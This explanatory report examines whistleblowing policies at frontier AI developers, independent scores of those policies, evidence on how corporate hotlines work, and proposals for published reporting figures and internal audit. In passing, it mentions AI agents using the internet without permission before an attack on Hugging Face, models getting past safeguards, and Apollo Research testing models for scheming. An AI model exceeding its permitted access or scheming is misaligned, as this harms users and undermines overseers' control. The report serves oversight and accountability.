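Google considers its whistleblowing policy already public. In late 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that anyone can read its code of conduct and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The code lists channels for reporting concerns and forbids retaliation, but the internal policies aren't public.

In its answers, Google said staff can report to a board member or committee, an ethics officer, the chief compliance or risk officer, the legal department, human resources or an outside party. The board or its audit committee oversees the system together with compliance, legal and human resources. Google said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If all this is accurate, Google's deadlines for responding to the researcher in the skipped-test example would be firmer than those OpenAI sets for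 safety concerns.

Two of Google's answers are hard to reconcile. Google said it fully protects staff who go outside the company when internal channels fail, and the question gave journalists as an example. But it also said its confidentiality agreements limit public disclosure. Google may have been thinking mainly of regulators, since OpenAI chose the same answer on protection and explained that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies. Google's answers leave it unclear whether a researcher who has waited 90 days without result may talk to a reporter.

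It's also unclear who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute couldn't identify a body at Google DeepMind that could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended appointing an executive risk officer. Until Google names the people who approve releases, an employee can't easily check whether her report went to one of them.

### Meta

Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff but not to the public. Its public code of conduct summarises the policy, and its hotline and harassment policy are also public.

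In 2026 Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a separate protocol for AI risks. The protocol would let staff report, anonymously if they chose, a breach of Meta's safety framework or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second category closely follows the wording of California's SB 53, so the law probably prompted the protocol.

Every report would go to Meta's internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. The director should understand a report about a missing hacking test, but the chief AI officer presumably wants Meta's models released. If that officer had approved the untested model, the researcher's report would go to the person with the most to lose from it. Anthropic had a similar problem under its December 2025 policy and changed the rules within months. Meta didn't mention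 the board in its description of the protocol, but if it counts as a large frontier developer under SB 53, it will have to share these reports with the board every quarter.

Meta's treatment of a former employee may discourage internal safety reports whatever the protocol contains, even though the case concerned a book and not a safety report. At Meta's request, an emergency arbitration ruling barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.

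### xAI

xAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it had a private policy, overseen by its compliance and legal staff. Employees could report to the legal department, human resources, a manager or a public authority. They could stay anonymous, but the policy specified no technical measures to protect their identity. It covered only violations of law, set no deadlines and didn't explicitly prohibit any of the forms of retaliation that the institute listed, such as dismissal or demotion.

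The researcher could use this channel to report the skipped test if skipping it broke SB 53, but not to report her concern that a lawful model might help someone make a biological weapon. The legal department is one of the recipients, so the general counsel's conflict of interest arises here too. But xAI gave these answers before SB 53 took effect and didn't return the 2026 survey, so it may have improved the policy since.

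xAI's rules on releases are also limited. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists xAI among nine developers whose frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a deployment decision. An employee who correctly reported such a breach might therefore be unable to point to any action the company had promised to take in response.

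### Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are unusually open about their whistleblowing systems, though it doesn't grade Microsoft. METR explains that under Microsoft's safety framework, staff rate a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical, using descriptions instead of numerical limits. Two experts could easily disagree about a rating, and even a well-run corporate hotline might not have anyone able to settle the disagreement.

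The French developer Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy, which isn't public, and an anonymous channel "for users to report potential issues or fraud concerns". Mistral must follow the EU whistleblowing directive if it has at least 50 workers, so its staff probably have more rights than its public documents suggest.

Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations of law or company policy to the compliance officer, and forbids retaliation. The copy the institute used comes from a 2014 SEC filing, long before the company's current AI models. The institute found no policy for DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the questions about whistleblowing.

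None of these three Chinese companies has published a safety framework either, so their staff have no public commitment to hold them to. Chinese rules require AI providers to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but that duty falls on the company, isn't aimed at catastrophic risks, and gives an engineer with a safety concern little guidance on whom to approach.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

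The institute examines reporting in three ways. It checks how much of a company's policy is public, rates the policy's quality, and looks at the company's record with employees who spoke up. For quality, its staff score 29 items from 0 to 10, using public documents and survey answers. The items fall into five groups:

- reporting channels and who can use them
- protection from retaliation
- investigations
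- checks on the system itself, such as audits and training
- provisions specific to AI safety

Most of the criteria come from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, the EU directive and guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce. The institute gives a company 0 on any item it has no information about. AIWI supported this work, so the scores aren't independent of AIWI's campaign for publication.

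The overall score appears to be the average of the five groups, but for three companies the printed figure doesn't match the individual scores, so the last column shows a recalculated figure.

| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026, as printed | July 2026, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
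| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Google scored 10 on all four AI safety items, but the institute printed its average for them as 9. Correcting this moves Google from second place to first, ahead of a company that publishes its safety reporting policy, although differences of a few tenths probably mean very little.

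Changes in scores between editions also may not reflect changes at the companies. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered a survey it had previously skipped, which doesn't show that anything changed for its staff. Google's score rose by 0.7 even though it told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute reported a score of 10 for Google on anonymous two-way communication with investigators in the late 2025 edition, but that score was 0 in July. OpenAI's score on the same item also fell from 10 to 0, although AIWI had praised its hotline for allowing such communication.

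The method's main weakness is that it scores documents and companies' descriptions of themselves, not what happens to reports. Mistral scored 0 on both acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, though the EU directive requires both. A company could also score well and still ignore reports made through its hotline. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

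The institute's review of companies' records tries to assess practice, but it relies on cases that became public. Google's list includes a British sales employee whose whistleblowing claim a tribunal dismissed. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no recorded cases, which could mean that staff are content or that they are too afraid to complain. Alibaba's record is more worrying. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The institute reports that the company had already ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager and later dismissed the employee too, accusing her of spreading false information.

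The scores are more useful for finding gaps than for ranking. None of the nine companies got any points for watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation, and only Google got any for letting reporters appeal. Only Meta scored above 0 on checks of the system itself, because of its training.

A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade for governance, a category that also covers its legal structure. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The experts choose how to weigh the evidence, so the grades don't show how much the reporting policies counted.

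### The Publish Your Policies campaign

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) launched a campaign in July 2025 to get OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral to publish their whistleblowing policies. Of the six, only OpenAI had published one.

In *AI Companies*, AIWI demands that companies at least publish a policy explaining whom it protects, what people can report, who investigates, how long each step takes, how to appeal, and when staff can go to the authorities or the public. Stating that a policy exists isn't enough. As a second step, AIWI wants companies to publish evidence of how well their reporting systems work.

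AIWI's best argument for making whistleblowing policies public is that it would help staff. A large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed didn't know or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. An employee could read a public policy at home, or show it to her own lawyer, without anyone at work learning that she was interested.

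Publication also lets outsiders find weaknesses, as AIWI did with OpenAI's first policy. AIWI accepts that a public policy can still be bad, and that a good one can fail if managers ignore it. It says companies such as ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro already publish theirs. Google may have a particular need for outside advice, since AIWI cites a comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

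The response has been mixed. Anthropic published its safety reporting policy that December, and OpenAI expanded its own a month later. AIWI's ratings page still marked Anthropic's policy as unpublished, perhaps because the page was out of date or because Anthropic keeps its general whistleblowing policy private. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published full policies by June 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

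### Reasons for keeping policies private

The companies have said little about why they don't publish their policies. The Future of Life Institute asks for a reason in its survey, and xAI gave none. Meta replied that all its personnel can read the policy and that its code of conduct summarises it. Staff may therefore not need the policy to be published, but that isn't a reason to keep it from everyone else. Google in effect answered that its code of conduct is sufficient.

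The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made a related argument when lobbying against laws containing whistleblower protections, saying that such laws could expose trade secrets. A whistleblower might reveal a trade secret, but a reporting policy mostly lists departments, deadlines and promises, and AIWI seems right that competitors would learn nothing valuable from it.

A more plausible worry is that staff and regulators could use a published promise against the company. If a developer publicly promised an outcome within 90 days and then ignored the researcher, she could cite the promise in a lawsuit, and a regulator might call it misleading. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise against publishing the policy, while employees would want it public so that they could hold the company to it.

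The EU's Code of Practice encourages companies to make their whistleblower policies readily available to workers, for instance on their websites, by listing this as an example of a healthy risk culture. Google, Mistral and xAI all signed the chapter that contains this example, but they can keep their policies private without breaking the Code.

The table shows the position in mid-2026, except that the details for Google and xAI come from their survey answers of late 2025.

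| Developer | Published policy | Anonymous channel | Who receives concerns | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only; internal policies not public | Yes, according to Google | Ethics, compliance, legal, human resources or an outside party | Yes, according to Google |
| Meta | Not public; summary in code of conduct | Planned for AI risks | For AI risks, as planned: governance function, chief AI officer, and director of alignment and risk | None mentioned in the plan for AI risks |
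| xAI | Not public | Yes, according to xAI | Legal, human resources or a manager | None listed by xAI |
| Mistral | Not public | Yes, according to Mistral | Not identified | Not identified |
| Alibaba | Code of ethics only; detailed rules not public | None identified | Compliance officer | None identified |
| DeepSeek | None found | None identified | Not identified | None identified |
| Z.ai | None found | None identified | Not identified | None identified |

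## How to tell whether a channel works

Most internal reports never become public, so it is hard to check whether a company handles them as it promises in its published policy. The best evidence comes from ordinary companies, where one researcher tested hotlines by using them and two others analysed nearly two million reports.

### Testing hotlines by using them

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent invented questions to the hotlines of large American companies for *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020). An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), explains how he did it. He drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized ones, and spread his questions over two months, using web forms or email. Each question described possible misconduct and asked what to do:

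- A city council member who could influence the company's zoning wants to use its car park for his child's school.
- Someone is holding back invoices.
- A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, which excludes an employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons.

Soltes also checked whether the hotlines worked. One company in five had at least one fault, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced messages or a link to the wrong web page. One company accepted anonymous reports by email only from its own staff accounts, which would identify the sender. At another, the employee who answered told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

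Soltes found that when a question did get through, more than 90% of companies replied in good time, and that they handled questions about harassment or discrimination roughly as readily as questions about money.

The answers varied widely. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One said its bribery policy prohibited the arrangement, while another was happy to help the community. Some companies thought holding back invoices could be fraud, and others considered it ordinary cash management. Given this disagreement, a quick answer from compliance staff about a missing hacking test deserves some caution.

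Soltes didn't reply to companies' follow-up questions, so he saw only the start of each case. He also thinks large companies probably have better hotlines than small ones. A company can answer hotline reports promptly and still fail to investigate them adequately, as he shows with the security company ADT. Its forensic audit manager wrote that the hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, which nobody investigated adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years could have led the company to a single theft. The manager estimated that acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000, but it grew to more than $100,000.

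A company's size and other characteristics explained little about how it responded. Soltes suspected that the people and procedures behind the hotline mattered more, but left later research to find out how. His results therefore don't show whether a compliance officer handles reports better than a lawyer or a safety lead.

An AI developer could run a similar test on itself by having an outside reviewer report that a required result seems to be missing from a recent release. The reviewer could then check who read the report, whether it reached the officer who approved the release, and whether the developer's answer was technically correct. A director should know about the exercise in advance, so that it doesn't take staff away from a real incident.

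### What two million reports show

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed internal reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. NAVEX, the largest provider of internal whistleblowing systems, gave them the data but withheld names and the text of the reports. The records run from 2004 to 2017, according to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*.

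A study of internal reporting hotlines found that companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures for lawsuits and settlements from an earlier draft of the study, which covered over 900 companies. Companies whose hotline use was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies vary, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. If greater hotline use were the cause, a company that would otherwise have paid $10 million in settlements over three years would pay about $8 million.

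Many reports can be a good sign because the total depends on both how many problems a company has and what share of them its staff report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10, while another has 60 and its staff report 30. The second company receives three times as many reports but has 30 unreported problems, compared with 90 at the first.

NAVEX's *Research*, an article about the study, describes leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports. But a company may receive none because it hasn't told its staff that the hotline exists, so an absence of reports doesn't show that the channel works.

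The study can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company might both advertise its hotline and treat its staff better, and so have more reports and fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Stubben and Welch controlled for differences between companies, but they couldn't randomly assign good management. Welch said in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* that larger and more profitable companies have more money for good governance. Fewer lawsuits might also mean that managers learned of complaints early and settled them quietly, which helps the company but may not protect later victims.

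Even so, the result is evidence that an increase in reports isn't always bad news. If the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. The draft also found no sign that heavier hotline use led to more reports to regulators.

### What may not carry over to AI developers

About 55% of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied were about human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination. Workplace safety made up 8.1%, and accounting, the subject for which Congress required the hotlines, only 0.7%. A report that a model has got past its safeguards doesn't resemble any of the common categories, so a company could handle the usual reports well and still not know what to do with this one.

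Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for a frontier developer. A large employer can expect some harassment claims every year, so a fall in their number is some evidence that its channel works. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never, and a developer that ignored every warning could go years without being sued for doing so. The researcher who thinks a fully tested model could help someone make a biological weapon may be describing a danger that breaks no law, so there might be no grounds to sue until after an attack.

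The number of reports is also harder to interpret. Safety researchers raise problems as part of their work, and OpenAI prefers them to do so during ordinary research. Few hotline reports could therefore mean that staff are afraid to report problems or that their managers listen to them. A small safety team might also make two reports one year and six the next by chance, whereas a company with 100,000 staff would have enough reports to show a trend.

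### The claim about retaliation

AIWI, citing Kohn and others, says that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases. Readers can't tell from this figure how risky internal reporting is unless they also know how many people report internally and how many report externally.

The table uses made-up numbers to show the problem. In each row, 10,000 employees report something and 100 of them bring retaliation cases. Of those 100, 90 had reported internally.

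| Made-up scenario | Reported internally | Cases per 100 internal reporters | Reported outside | Cases per 100 outside reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people report internally | 9,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| People use both routes equally | 5,000 | 1.8 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Almost everyone reports internally | 9,800 | 0.9 | 200 | 5 |

In all three rows, internal reporters bring 90% of the cases. The two routes are equally risky in the first row, the internal route is nine times as risky in the second, and the outside route is more than five times as risky in the third. An employee who knew only the 90% figure couldn't tell which row applied to her.

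Counting court cases also makes it hard to compare retaliation against people who report internally and people who report to the government. Many people who suffer retaliation never sue, and those who do may have reported both ways, so researchers have to decide which group to count them in. The two groups may also report different things. If people go straight to a regulator mainly when they have strong evidence of a crime, their employers might be more eager to punish them, or more afraid of being caught retaliating.

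A better study would follow people from their first report, record which reporting channel they used, and count how many lost their jobs or were passed over for promotion within a year or two. Until someone does that, the legal argument for caution is stronger than the statistical one. After *Digital Realty*, someone who reports securities fraud only inside the company has no protection from retaliation under Dodd-Frank, however common retaliation is.

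### Figures a developer could publish

Welch told Financial Advisor that boards should demand data on internal reports, and that ideally the public would have it too. A frontier developer could start with five statistics, though each can be misleading on its own.

| Figure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received per 100 staff | Whether staff know about the channel and use it | A rise can come from more problems or from more trust |
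| Share of reports that are anonymous | Whether staff are afraid to give their names | It can fall because the company discourages anonymity |
| Time to close a report | Whether reports sit unread | Investigators can close difficult cases too early |
| Share of reports substantiated | Whether investigators ever agree with the people who report | A low share can come from weak reports or from weak investigations |
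| Retaliation claims | Whether people say they suffered for reporting | Frightened staff may not complain |

Soltes found that 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and that companies likely to have weak financial controls did so more often. Such a company might cite its high share of named reports as evidence that staff are willing to give their names, even though it discouraged them from reporting anonymously.

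Developers should also publish the figures for safety concerns separately from those for misconduct. OpenAI can close a safety review after finding that the right people made the decision, even if nobody has judged whether the decision was safe. Counting such a review as a resolved report would make the channel look more effective than it is.

No frontier developer appears to publish these figures. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, calls publishing them "Level 2 transparency", and OpenAI had not committed to it by late 2025, according to Transformer. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, but AIWI found that it included no performance indicators and did not promise regular public reports. Developers should already have much of the information, since California requires the largest ones to share reports with their directors every quarter, and Anthropic has promised its board similar updates.

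Publishing figures on safety reports could expose the people who make them. If a developer announced that it had received and substantiated one anonymous report that spring, colleagues might guess who had made it. Publishing yearly totals instead would reduce the risk, and an outside body could combine the figures of several small developers.

A sixth figure, the number of warnings the company missed, might be more informative than the other five. After each AI safety incident, the company could find out whether any employee had noticed the problem earlier, whether they told anyone, and what happened next. OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so that would count as a missed warning even if nobody filed a hotline report. A developer with few reports and many missed warnings would have a bad channel, no matter how quickly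 it closed its cases.

### The proposal for internal audit

Figures that a company compiles about itself need checking. Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, could do this. Gomez and colleagues describe how it might work at a frontier developer, and propose that auditors work at three levels.

| Level | What auditors would test |
|---|---|
| The model | Whether safety evaluations reflect how the model really behaves, and whether filters stop harmful outputs when someone tries to get round them |
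| The systems around it | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether problems reach them |

Reporting channels belong mainly to the third level. Auditors could sample closed reports and check whether anyone had judged their own work. But an audit that examined only governance might approve a sensible procedure that nobody followed. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, which had written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach but failed to fix known weaknesses in its systems. Auditors would therefore have to interview staff and read incident records as well as policies. At OpenAI, that would include asking the on-call staff why they let the hacking test continue on 27 June.

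A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. In the paper's sample plan, auditors spend 100 days evaluating a model's hacking ability and 80 on incident response. They report their findings to management and the board, which would also suit the assurance role in the EU's Code of Practice. They should work apart from the product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models. That last condition would be hard to meet for a developer that pays its staff partly in shares.

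Few people understand both auditing and frontier models. A developer could train its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or keep a small internal team and bring in specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues think the third option offers the best balance. Internal auditors could keep the most sensitive material to themselves, while outside experts add skill and make the results more credible. A developer could also recruit auditors from its safety team, but they shouldn't audit controls they recently helped design.

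The most serious objection is that anyone who sees the technical evidence auditors need to judge a model's safety could leak it. The paper suggests secure rooms, monitored sessions and temporary access. Apollo Research, for instance, had limited access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models while it tested them for scheming. If a company still refuses access, its auditors should say that they can offer only "limited assurance". This seems a good rule, because a board that reads this can ask what the auditors weren't allowed to see.

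Audits may also be too slow. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, a company would release about three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. It could establish why nobody ran the hacking test, but it would be little help in deciding whether to withdraw the model that week. Automated checks could confirm that each required result exists before a release, though someone would have to check the automated system.

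More frequent audits would also take safety staff away from their own work. That seems acceptable for the skipped test, since an auditor needs only the list of required tests and the folder of results. Nobody has tested the proposal at a frontier developer, so its benefits there remain unproven.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Internal controls are a company's own checks, such as a rule that nobody can release a model until the hacking test's results are on file. An external auditor could check whether staff follow that rule, and would have less reason than the approving officer to excuse a missing result.

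OpenAI says its November agreements with four outside evaluators support its commitments under the accord, but none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An auditor with the same limits could do good technical work without opening the reporting channel's records. The companies could make the accord much more useful to their staff by giving the auditor access to closed reports and letting the auditor tell the board committee about any report that was sent to the person it was about.
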